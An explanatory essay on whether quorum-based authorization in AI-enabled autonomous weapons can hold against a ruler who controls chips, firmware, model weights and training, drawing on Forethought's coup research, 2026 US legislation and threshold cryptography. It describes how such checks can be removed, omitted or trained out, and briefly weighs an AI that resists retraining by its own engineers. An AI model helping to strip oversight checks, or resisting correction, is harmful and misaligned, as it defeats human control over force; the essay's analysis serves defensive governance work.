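# Whether authorization requirements in autonomous weapons can survive control of weights and hardware

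## Authorization requirements in autonomous weapons and what lies beneath them

An autonomous weapon can find, choose and attack targets without further human action once somebody has switched it on. Designers can give such a weapon an authorization requirement, a rule that it may use force only after named people or bodies approve. The question is whether the rule can hold against a ruler, meaning the person or small group at the head of a state who commands the weapons programme. The ruler may also control the AI model inside the weapon, the software that starts it and the supply of chips it runs on.

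AI-enabled weapons are already in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with publicly documented autonomous or AI capabilities, from attack drones to battlefield planning software, and marks 14 as deployed by 2024. One is Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI to pick it out.

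The worry about rulers starts from the fact that soldiers can refuse orders and machines may not. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, various commanders refused their orders. In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, the research group Forethought says those refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse, nobody is left to do so. Making the AI more obedient to its commander doesn't help, because the danger is an AI that loyally serves the leader of a coup. Forethought wants people to work out remedies, including multi-party authorization.

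Requiring approval from several parties is meant to restore the ability to refuse that soldiers had, but in a weaker form. A soldier who walks away leaves the operation with one fewer person, while an approver who says no only withholds permission. Whether that also reduces the force available to the ruler depends on how the engineers built the weapon.

A fleet of 20,000 armed drones might need approval to attack from a quorum of any three of five approvers: the head of government, the defence minister, a court, a legislative committee and an inspector. A head of government who appoints a loyal defence minister starts with two approvals and needs one more, so the court, the committee and the inspector can stop a mission only if they all refuse. A quorum of four would force the head of government to win over two of those three, but the country could then lose the use of its drones in a real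 war if any two approvers were dead, asleep or unreachable. Both cases assume that the drones cannot fire without a quorum.

### Keys and signatures

Encryption scrambles data with a key, which is a long number, so that anyone without the key sees only noise. Keys are commonly 128 binary digits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 different keys. A machine testing a trillion of them every second would need around 10^19 years to get through them all. Attackers facing a sound cipher therefore tend to look for the key where its owner stores it or in the memory of a device that is using it.

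A digital signature shows who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it since. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. From the message and the private key, the signer's device computes a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message, and the test fails if even one character of the message has changed. In practice, only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes.

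In the drone example, each approver signs an order that states an area, a time window, a set of targets and a serial number. Without the serial number, a staff officer could record three genuine approvals for one attack and resend them within the time window to launch a second attack that nobody had approved. Software on the drone checks the signatures against five public keys in its memory and unlocks the weapon once it finds three valid ones.

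That final step is the weak point. The signatures are very hard to forge, but the instruction that acts on them is ordinary code, such as "if three signatures are good, allow firing". Anyone who can edit the code can delete that condition or replace the five public keys with five of their own. A rule built this way is a software check, and the drone can fire without it. The alternative is a key-dependent weapon, which leaves the factory with something essential missing until the approvers jointly supply a key. For instance, its AI model might be encrypted, and deleting a line of code would not decrypt it.

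### The layers, from the chip up

Who can edit the code depends on the layers beneath it, starting with the processor chip. The chip's maker builds into the silicon a small start-up program that nobody can rewrite and a fingerprint of one public key. Together these form the root of trust, on which all the chip's later security checks depend. When the drone powers up, it begins a sequence called secure boot. The start-up program first checks the signature on the firmware, the low-level software that starts the device and decides what else it will run. If the signature is invalid, the drone stops there. Otherwise, the firmware runs and checks the operating system in the same way, the operating system checks the targeting software, and the targeting software loads the AI model.

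A ruler who can have chips made to order can have them made with a different public key or without the test. Chips already in the fleet are harder to change because the fingerprint is permanent, but a ruler who holds the matching private key doesn't need to change them. The ruler's engineers can write firmware that leaves out the approval step or accepts altered software above it, sign it, and send it out as a routine update. All 20,000 drones will correctly accept it as genuine, because a signature proves where software came from, not what it does.

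The model weights are a layer above the firmware and ordinary software. They are the numbers, set by training, that determine what an AI model does. Older autonomous weapons had nothing comparable. Israel's Harpy, a drone of the late 1980s that homes in on radar, relied on simple tracking functions and behaved predictably, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note. Weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a readable copy can load it into a different drone whose software has no approval step. A designer might instead train the model to refuse any mission without a quorum, but anyone who can retrain the model can remove that refusal.

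The training pipeline is the data, code and computing power that produce the weights. A ruler who controls it can change what the model treats as a target, from a foreign army's armoured vehicles to a crowd with banners. Sealing the pipeline once the drones arrive would be impractical, because the model may need retraining for new conditions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. A fleet that may have to fight in both will need new weights from time to time, so there has to be a legitimate channel for replacing them, and someone could use the same channel to make an illegitimate change.

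The last of these is the command link, the radio or satellite connection that carries orders and approvals to the drones and their reports back. Its operator cannot forge an approver's signature, but can delay a message that withdraws approval, or cut the link and leave the drones to do whatever their software does out of contact. The link also carries any attestation, a signed report from a drone on what software it is running.

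### Three opponents

A check that defeats one attacker may be useless against another, and an authorization requirement may face three quite different ones. An enemy soldier or a thief may capture a drone. A unit of the state's own forces may go rogue and try to use its drones without orders. Or the state that owns and builds the drones may itself want the check gone. What each of them has to work with, layer by layer, looks roughly like this for a state that makes its own chips:

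| Layer | Enemy with a captured drone | Rogue unit | State that owns and builds the drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A few samples to take apart | Many, in working order | Can order new ones to its own design |
| Root of trust | Can attack it in a laboratory | Can attack it, with poorer equipment | Decides whose public key goes in |
| Firmware | Can study it, cannot sign a new version | Can install only what others have signed | Signs new versions |
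| Model weights | An encrypted copy, if the designers were careful | The same, in every drone it holds | The originals |
| Training pipeline | None | None | All of it |
| Command link | Can jam it | Has genuine radios and passwords | Runs it |

Most security engineering guards against capture by an enemy and use by a rogue unit. To protect captured weapons, engineers use anti-tamper casings and sensors that detect interference and erase the secrets inside. These work best when the attacker has few samples and little time. To stop a rogue unit, a higher authority usually keeps the codes, as nuclear states have done with some of their warheads.

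Both defences assume that the state is the party being protected. The state specifies the tamper sensors, employs the technicians who reset them after a false alarm, and is the higher authority that keeps the codes. If the state is the attacker, its engineers can work from its own blueprints and practise on as many drones as they like. The omission argument is that the state, unlike a thief, can also leave the authorization requirement out of the next batch, which takes no skill in breaking locks.

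The table overstates the state's control in one respect. Few countries make their own advanced chips, and even in those that do, a court or a separate agency could hold the firmware signing key. How much of the right-hand column one person controls therefore depends on law and supply as well as engineering.

### What the United States requires today

The main American rule on autonomy in weapon systems, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its 2023 version also requires senior officials to review new systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase about judgment has never been clearly defined. One officer can supply the judgment, and the senior officials approve a type of weapon rather than each use of it, so the directive does not require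 multi-party approval for each use of force. Forethought adds that, as a directive, it could be rescinded at any time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no binding standards in any country for how states design, validate or deploy military AI.

Some recent evidence shows how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance in this area, though it concerns a different document. In 2021 the department issued a memo with six tenets for "responsible AI", which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, after surveying one official from each. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four of the ten officials reported that their project's requirements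 were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps staff learn the guidelines had authority from 2023 to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to define the oversight office's duties more clearly and to address the understaffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

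Ten officials are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps towards the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that a memo is weaker than a department instruction. Still, the department wrote these guidelines for itself, and they place very little burden on a commander. A requirement to get a court's signature before a mission would be a much heavier burden, and an office with three staff could hardly check whether the firmware on 20,000 drones still contained it.

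Congress has been considering firmer requirements for the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the existing review process into law and define what human judgment means in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. At the same time, it urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

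Part of the language comes from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Mark Kelly of Arizona. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would bar the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. This is the provision that bears most directly on a ruler with domestic opponents. It limits whom the weapons may be used on, but neither account of the draft mentions a second approver or any part of the weapon that would stop working if a president ignored the rule.

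On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced a separate U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which goes into more technical detail. It would require anti-tamper mechanisms. An unmanned weapon that lost contact would be barred from attacking any target an authorized operator had not already selected. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to jointly verify the design before development began.

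The joint check by three officials is the closest thing in these proposals to a quorum, but it applies to the design, and all three officials answer to the president. Schiff's bill gives "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force to a single designated commander, the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. The bill would also have the department monitor whether each system continues to resist interference by "unauthorized parties". That term covers the enemy and perhaps a rogue unit but not, in any ordinary sense, someone installing a firmware update that the defence secretary has ordered. These limits follow from the bill's purpose, which is to keep a human commander in charge of the machine, not to restrain the people above that commander.

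None of these provisions was law by mid-November 2026. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the defence bill on 14 July in protest at the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that ties it to a disputed voter identification bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House text would require updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add robust guardrails to the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). On 12 November Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure on technology cooperation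 with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

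## The case that a ruler can leave the check out

An ungated weapon has no authorization requirement, either because someone took it out or because nobody put it in. According to the omission argument, a ruler who wants ungated weapons can get them without breaking any cryptography:

1. An authorization requirement is a design choice. The weapon could find, choose and attack targets without it.
2. Whoever commands the design, training and production of weapons can make an equivalent weapon that lacks the requirement.
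3. The ruler commands all of these.
4. So the requirement lasts only while the ruler consents to it or cannot replace the force that has it.

In the example of 20,000 drones that need three approvals out of five, a head of government who can't win over the court can have the next 20,000 built to operate without its signature, and so has no need to forge it.

Much of this argument comes from people who want such checks. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, suggests that orders to military AI might need approval from several high-ranking officials, with a possible judicial veto. It also acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards while seizing power. Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he wants military AIs to refuse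 illegal orders, as soldiers must, but thinks this is no use if someone can just reprogram them.

### Removal, new build and conversion

A ruler could get ungated weapons in three ways, and a protection that blocks one of them may do nothing about the others.

Removing the check means changing weapons that are already in service. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson describes a head of state who installs loyal software on the military's robots. Opponents can't install their own software because the government controls the machines. Anti-tamper protection is relevant in this case because someone has to tamper with a device that already contains the check.

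A ruler can leave the old fleet alone and order a new one built without the approval check. Anti-tamper protection does nothing in this case, because nobody opens a casing or trips a sensor. Attestation doesn't help much either, because the old drones will still correctly report that their approval software is intact, and the new ones need not report to anyone outside the ruler's circle.

A ruler could make weapons from civilian machines that never had a check, such as delivery drones or factory robots. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the machines' owner could call them general-purpose robots and their manufacture ordinary industrial production. People might disagree about how easy the robots were to weaponize and what the law said about it. Forethought would therefore judge a factory by what it could produce rather than by its purpose, and put similar guardrails on any group of robots that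 someone could quickly repurpose for a coup.

| Protection | Removal | New build | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tamper casing and sensors | Hinders it, unless the ruler's own technicians can switch them off | No effect | No effect on machines that lack them |
| Firmware signing key held by a court | Stops the ruler from signing altered firmware | No effect if the new chips trust a different key | No effect, though the civilian maker's own key may be an obstacle |
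| Weights encrypted under the approvers' keys | Stops it, unless the ruler has a readable copy | No effect if the ruler has a readable copy or another model | No effect |
| Inspection of the existing fleet | Can reveal it | No effect | No effect |
| Oversight of weapons research and factories | Little effect | Can reveal or stop it | Works only if it covers civilian plants too |

Forethought divides the problem in much the same way. Its table of proposed rules pairs each rule with the kind of coup it would prevent. Spreading control over military AI among several people is meant to prevent a "flawed command structure", in which the state's official AI forces obey one person. A different rule, that nobody should pursue powerful AI weapons research without substantial government oversight, addresses the danger that someone secretly builds a new force. Forethought evidently doesn't expect an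 approval rule on one fleet to stop somebody from building a second.

### Whether the check is only a design choice

The first premise is hard to dispute when the check is software. Approvers provide permission, which a drone doesn't physically need in order to fly. Israel's Harpy could attack radars in the 1980s without approval from a quorum.

A drone with encrypted weights can't do its job without the key. But whoever encrypted the weights started with a readable copy, and a ruler who still has that copy can load it into a drone that needs no key. The approvers could prevent this only if they held something that the ruler could neither copy nor replace.

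A refusal trained into the AI is also a design choice, and whoever holds the weights can train it out. Shulman said in his 80,000 Hours interview that the AIs should therefore also prevent illegal attempts to interfere with how they refuse orders. In his own 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson imagined a system that would accept a fundamental change to its rules only after verifying that a very wide group of people had agreed to it. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested 90% of US citizens as an example.

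That would amount to a quorum for retraining, and it might work well against removal. The obvious drawback is that an AI able to resist a ruler's engineers could also resist engineers trying to fix an honest mistake. Such a quorum also wouldn't stop a factory from making new drones with a different AI that never had any principles, even if the AI in the old drones defended its own perfectly.

### What it takes to replace the force

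A ruler needs less than the "equivalent" weapon specified in the second premise. A force meant to hold a capital city against unarmed people and a few police units can be much smaller than a fleet designed for a foreign war, and it doesn't have to cope with jamming, air defences or long distances. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson guessed in the 80,000 Hours interview that 10,000 drones might be enough to take the key sites and intimidate the key people, if the AI were also very good at political strategy.

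Davidson told AXRP that controlling 10% of the military's AIs could be enough for a coup if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The figure is a guess made in conversation, but there is a reason to think the number could be small. Davidson relies on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which argues that a military coup succeeds by convincing the armed forces that it has already succeeded, because nobody wants to fight for the losing side.

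An authorization requirement on the official fleet could protect a rival force that has no such requirement, because it makes the official fleet more likely to do nothing. Suppose the head of government has a loyal defence minister and a private force of 2,000 drones that need no authorization. The official fleet has 20,000 drones, but it needs approval from three of five approvers to fight back, and the head of government and defence minister, who are both in on the plot, are two of the five. The court, the legislative committee and the inspector must therefore all sign quickly, even though one of them may have been arrested that day.

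So how hard is it to get the 2,000? It helps to go through what the ruler would need.

Leaving a check out of an existing drone takes much less engineering work than designing a drone. The airframe, motors, sensors and warhead can stay as they are, but a team has to produce, test and sign a version of the software with no approval step.

*Data and computing power.* A ruler who controls the official fleet's training pipeline already has its data and weights. A model trained to recognise armoured vehicles would need new data to pick out people in city streets, but states could collect it from their many street cameras. Computing power shouldn't be a serious obstacle for a model small enough to run on a drone, since the billion-dollar training runs that Forethought discusses are for the largest general-purpose models.

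The argument is weakest today on factories. Drones need batteries, motors, chips and explosives, and even a rich state needs time to build a production line. Forethought says that building a significant military force is still slow and visible, and takes so many people that secrecy is virtually impossible. But a state at war or preparing for one may already have drone factories running day and night. Forethought also gives the example that a head of state could abuse procurement procedures to build up a personal guard. A slower route begins with civilian industry. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson describes an industrial base so large and automated that its owner could switch it to making weapons within a few months, and adds that the threat of doing so might be enough.

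The ruler may not need secrecy. Davidson points out to AXRP that a company planting hidden loyalties in its AI has to worry about getting caught, while a president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step. Drones have never checked whether an order was legal before following it, so a president could present a fleet without this check as normal, particularly during a confrontation with a rival power. Opponents would object, and the outcome would depend on politics rather than engineering.

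### Replacing the engineers who might refuse

A ruler who does want secrecy has to worry about leaks from staff. Suppose each person who knows about the ungated drones has an independent 1% chance of telling somebody who will act on it. If 1,000 people know, the chance that the secret survives is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If ten people know, it is about 90%. Real people don't decide independently, since one resignation may encourage others and one arrest may silence them. Even so, the secret is much more likely to survive if far fewer people know it.

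Forethought thinks AI would let a ruler build weapons without relying on people who could refuse or tell a journalist. Its argument starts from AI that is better than the top human experts at designing weapons and can run in millions of copies. A single project's AI systems could then do more thinking about military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Once AI and robots can also do the physical work, design and manufacturing need no human staff. If only a few people have access to such AI, whether heads of state or company executives, their opponents can't match what it builds or perhaps even find out about it.

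Forethought published this forecast in April 2025 and said that it depended on AI far more advanced than existed then. The physical half is particularly demanding because it requires robots that can replace manual workers across a whole factory, which Forethought agrees would take significant technological progress. It quotes a rough estimate by Todd that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 as production grows, but lower costs wouldn't make the robots capable of the work. Davidson told AXRP that a route through secret automated factories making extraordinary new weapons relies on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence.

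The omission argument can hold even if AI can't replace factory workers. Drones without the authorization check may be physically identical to drones with it, in which case a worker fitting motors can't tell which kind they are building. Only the people who write, test and sign the software, and those who test the first few drones at a firing range, would know. A ruler could keep all the human factory workers and replace only that small group with AI. The group's work is mostly ordinary software engineering, which AI has taken on much sooner than factory work. So for a new build that copies an existing drone, AI that can replace the people who would know could arrive well before the AI that Forethought describes.

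Forethought wants AI systems to refuse to help with coups and to alert independent people when somebody asks for such help. This would be a real obstacle for an official who rents access to a model from a company that monitors its use. But a ruler who has the weights and runs them on government computers can remove this check in the same way as the one on the drones.

Davidson also said on AXRP that a military would have hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, so it might be very hard for one small group to make sure it controlled them all. Contractors might also review the designs and notice flaws. But he was talking about an AI company trying to plant secret loyalties throughout a country's armed forces, which is a far bigger task than equipping one force with one type of drone. These difficulties would hinder a ruler who wants to take over the whole military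 by stealth much more than one who wants 2,000 drones around the parliament building.

### Whether the ruler commands the makers

The third premise, that the ruler commands design, training and production, varies most between countries. Davidson told AXRP that the leaders of China and Russia had already completed perhaps half the steps towards total control, and that trying to prevent the rest sometimes felt "a bit hopeless". Other countries could refuse to sell them powerful AI, but Davidson worries that this would only delay them, because China will eventually build its own and sell it to any autocracy that wants it.

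In the United States, private companies make the most capable models. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that one of these companies, Anthropic, refused to license its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or, for the time being, for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon had demanded that the models be available for every lawful use, and a $200 million contract collapsed, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it, and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

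Two courts have ruled on this, with different results. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked the measures. She still left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court was the DC Circuit, and one judge dissented (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

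The dispute was over contract terms, and nobody was attempting a coup. But it is a fair test of one of Forethought's reasons for optimism, that a government can't unilaterally change the terms of service for AI it buys. That turned out to be true but didn't protect much, because the Pentagon could stop doing business with Anthropic and punish the company without changing its terms. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon could stop doing business with it.

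Switching suppliers can be difficult, however. CIGI says that American forces relied on Claude for operations in Iran, including intelligence assessments and strike planning, because it was vital to Maven, Palantir's military decision-making platform. A ruler in that position has to find a substitute and fit it into systems in daily use. But the third premise requires only that the ruler command one maker that is good enough. For refusal to work as a check, every capable supplier would have to refuse, and keep refusing while a rival could win the contract by agreeing.

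Davidson is more hopeful about what governments could achieve if they prepared carefully. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested that an automated military could be more resistant to coups than a human one, because designers might be surer of how AIs would behave than anyone can be of how soldiers would. Shulman, in his own 80,000 Hours interview, wants rival political factions to audit the AIs jointly and approve their motives, preferably by a large supermajority. Both proposals deny the third premise rather than the first two, because they describe a country in which the ruler doesn't control the training of its weapons. Both also depend on somebody setting up this arrangement before a ruler has reason to prevent it.

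### "Never" and "not for ever"

The omission argument has a strong conclusion, that no check can ever hold, and a weaker one, that no check holds forever against a ruler who controls design, training and production. The two are easy to confuse.

The premises support only the weak conclusion, that a ruler could build a force without the authorization check. The strong conclusion, that the ruler will have such a force when the ruler needs it, also requires either that the existing force can be replaced instantly, or that every ruler starts preparing years in advance and nobody stops them.

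The strong version would also wrongly imply that a soldier's refusal could never matter, since a president can replace disloyal soldiers by recruiting a special guard, promoting friends and dismissing officers who ask questions. When South Korean commanders refused President Yoon's orders in December 2024, their refusal mattered. Yoon had been in office for more than two and a half years and could in principle have replaced them, but he hadn't. A removable check can matter in the same way, by making a ruler prepare and wait.

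Even the weak conclusion holds only if the ruler controls everything the second premise requires. The ruler lacks that control if a court holds the only readable weights, or if the chips come from a country that won't sell them for this purpose. The ruler might still find a way to get the weights or chips, but the omission argument alone doesn't show how.

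## The case for weapons that cannot run without the approvers' keys

The omission argument leaves approvers one way to stop a ruler who commands every engineer and factory, which is to hold something that the weapon needs and the ruler can neither copy nor replace. Supporters of key-dependent weapons think a cryptographic key can meet these conditions.

Supporters of this design argue that an engineer can delete a software check but can't recreate a missing key by editing the code. Without the key, the targeting software loads random numbers in place of its trained weights and can't tell a tank from a bus. A ruler can order an officer to skip a procedure, but an officer who doesn't have the 256-bit key can't supply it even if ordered to.

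Nuclear engineers had a similar problem with early permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that stop anyone arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher authority. They attached these locks to the weapon's wiring, then realised that a thief could wire around them. The design of later PALs is secret. One guess is that the code decrypts the timing data for setting off the explosives, so the bomb couldn't detonate properly if a thief cut out the lock.

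Approvers who hold a key can also destroy it. Suppose the head of government and the defence minister are plotting a coup, and each of the five approvers holds one part of a key that takes three parts to rebuild. The other three approvers (the court, the legislative committee and the inspector) can erase their parts, leaving the plotters with only two. The 20,000 drones then have no targeting model until somebody trains a new one.

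### Splitting a key among five approvers

*How to Share a Secret*, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, describes a better way to share the key than cutting it into five pieces. If the key were cut up, losing any piece would disable the fleet, and anyone with four pieces would need to guess only the remaining fifth.

Shamir's secret sharing relies on the fact that two points fix a line and three points fix a parabola. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) gives the general rule that the secret is the constant term of a polynomial of degree t, and any t + 1 shares recover it. A quorum of three therefore needs a polynomial of degree two, which is a parabola.

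Take a toy secret, 7, and do all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. A dealer picks two random numbers, here 2 and 3, and writes

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

The head of government gets f(1) = 12. The defence minister gets f(2) = 23, which reduces to 6. The court gets f(3) = 6, the committee f(4) = 12 and the inspector f(5) = 7. The inspector's share happens to equal the secret, but the inspector can't know that.

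The secret is f(0), the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. For any parabola, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), so the head of government, the minister and the court can compute the secret as 3·12 − 3·6 + 6 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. The court, the committee and the inspector use the multipliers 10, −15 and 6 and get 60 − 180 + 42 = −78, which is also 7 modulo 17. The multipliers depend only on who takes part, so they can be public.

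Suppose the head of government and the minister try it alone. They can work out that the secret is 3·12 − 3·6 plus the court's share, which simplifies to the court's share plus 1, modulo 17. If the court has 0, the secret is 1. If it has 6, the secret is 7, and if it has 16, the secret is 0. Each of the 17 possible shares gives a different secret, and the dealer's random choices made them all equally likely. The two of them therefore know no more about the secret than a stranger does, and a faster computer won't help them. Real systems do the same arithmetic with a prime number of about 77 digits instead of 17.

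### Using the key without putting it together

A dealer who knows the secret could tell the ruler, but the approvers can do without a dealer by generating the key together. Each of the five draws a random parabola, sends the other four their points on it and keeps the fifth. Each then adds up the five numbers they hold. The totals lie on a new parabola, the sum of the five, and its secret is the sum of five starting values. No one has seen all five. Practical versions also make each approver publish data that lets the others check their points, because one dishonest approver could otherwise hand out inconsistent numbers and leave the fleet with a key that nobody could rebuild.

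The approvers then publish a matching public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only their joint secret opens. If three of them pooled their shares to open it, whoever did the sum would have the secret from then on. Threshold decryption avoids this. In a common scheme, opening a message means taking a number c that comes with it and raising c to the power of the secret, which is c^7 in the toy case. The head of government sends back c^12, the minister c^6 and the court c^6. The drone combines these with the same multipliers as before:

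(c^12)^3 × (c^6)^−3 × c^6 = c^24

The scheme uses a number system in which powers repeat every 17 steps, so c^24 equals c^7, and the message opens. Nobody learns the 7 or anyone else's share, because with realistic numbers, working back from c^12 to 12 is infeasible. The approvers have opened only this message and must cooperate again to open the next.

In a threshold signature, three approvers use their shares to produce a single ordinary signature, which anyone can test against one public key. This is convenient for a fleet of 20,000 drones, because none of them needs a record of who the approvers are. But a drone that relies on a threshold signature alone still depends on a software check, however strong the cryptography. The weapon depends on the approvers' keys only if the approvers must decrypt something it needs to run.

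Approvers also retire, die and lose elections. When the inspector leaves, the approvers can replace everyone's shares without changing the secret. They jointly choose a random parabola that is zero at x = 0, in this example 5x + x², and add its values to the old shares. The new inspector receives the last of the new shares.

| Approver | Old share | Added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 12 | 6 | 1 |
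| Defence minister | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Court | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Legislative committee | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Inspector | 7 | 16 | 6 |

The new shares still give 3·1 − 3·3 + 13 = 7, so the drones need no change. If the former inspector combines the old share, 7, with the new shares of the court and the committee, the result is 13, which is wrong. But three old shares would still work, so at least three of the five approvers must really delete theirs.

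### One mission from start to finish

The hardware side of such a weapon resembles what companies want for protecting commercial models on devices they don't control. Naskar (2026), in *Tessera*, sets out a design for chips that decrypt weights only as they use them. With a quorum added, a mission could go like this:

1. Before deployment, the training centre encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key and encrypts that key with the approvers' public key. The drone stores both.
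2. Commanders draw up an order for a particular area and time window. The drone's chip sends an attestation of the software it is running.
3. Three approvers examine the order and the attestation. They sign the order jointly, and each sends a partial decryption that only this drone's chip can read.
4. A protected part of the chip combines the three parts, recovers the weights key and passes it to a decryption circuit that other software can't read.
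5. The circuit decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time as the AI processor fetches them. Readable weights exist only in the processor's own small memory.
6. When the time window closes, the chip erases the key and overwrites that memory, which leaves the drone with an encrypted file again.

The encryption should also detect changes to the file. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) explains that an attacker might otherwise flip bits in the encrypted weights, watch how the outputs change and gradually work out a copy.

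Decryption should barely slow the drone down. On three existing computers, Naskar measured 4 to 17 nanoseconds to prepare the decryption of a 64-byte block and 39 to 72 nanoseconds to fetch data from memory, so the chip can prepare the decryption while it waits for the data. Nobody has yet manufactured the chip, but Naskar used a model to project a 1.6% loss of memory bandwidth.

The drone needs the key to run its AI model, but the key does not limit where the drone can use the model. A model that recognises armoured vehicles at the border also recognises them in the capital. Once the approvers have released the key for a border battle, the order's limits on area and time still depend entirely on a software check inside the chip.

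### What people have proposed and built

The general idea predates the current wave of military AI. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) examined whether several parties could train a model together so that each had to consent to every later use and training step. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) called for proofs of concept of such shared control using protected hardware, an approach it described as hypothetical.

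Some parts of this scheme now exist. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that comes close to steps 2 to 4 of the mission. Several parties hold shares of a key and release them only to protected hardware that attests it is running approved code. The hardware then assembles the key internally. But the platform uses this key to decrypt users' requests when somebody disputes an AI's answer, not to lock the weights.

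The Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance* project, with the company Mithril Security, produced a proof of concept in which a single custodian lends a model to a borrower, who runs it without direct access to the weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes AI chips whose rules can change only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, authorize the update. It also discusses firmware that would shut a chip down unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed its permission to run.

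All of these are for data centres, cloud services or commercial devices, and none makes a weapon's operation depend on a quorum. The cryptography would be easy to adapt to weapons, but political agreement might be harder to reach. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts severe political challenges for detailed international regulation of mobile AI devices such as weapons.

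### The copy that the trainer kept

Commercial schemes protect a model's owner from its customers, so it doesn't matter that the owner has the readable weights. In a key-dependent weapon, the owner is the state. The ruler's engineers had the readable weights just before step 1 of the mission, and by the omission argument, any copy they kept would let the ruler use the weapon without the approvers. Keeping a copy is easy, since a model with a billion weights takes up about two gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

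The engineers can't prove that they kept no copy of the key, because a record of one deletion doesn't rule out other copies. Defence planners would also have a legitimate reason to keep one. If an enemy strike killed three of the five approvers and their shares were lost, the country would lose the use of its drones, so somebody would suggest leaving a spare key in the ministry's safe. Anyone who could open the safe could then authorize the drones' use alone.

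Supporters answer that the approvers' technicians should watch the whole training run, which would take place on machines that encrypt the weights with the approvers' public key before saving them to disk. Watching only the end of the run wouldn't be enough, because engineers save the model many times during training and a late version is nearly as good as the finished one. The technicians would also have to return for every retraining.

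Chips like Petrie and Aarne's might enforce this more reliably than human observers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the protection built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others in the most advanced AI development after a manufacturer starts work. But a drone's model is small enough to train on the older chips, which would still be around.

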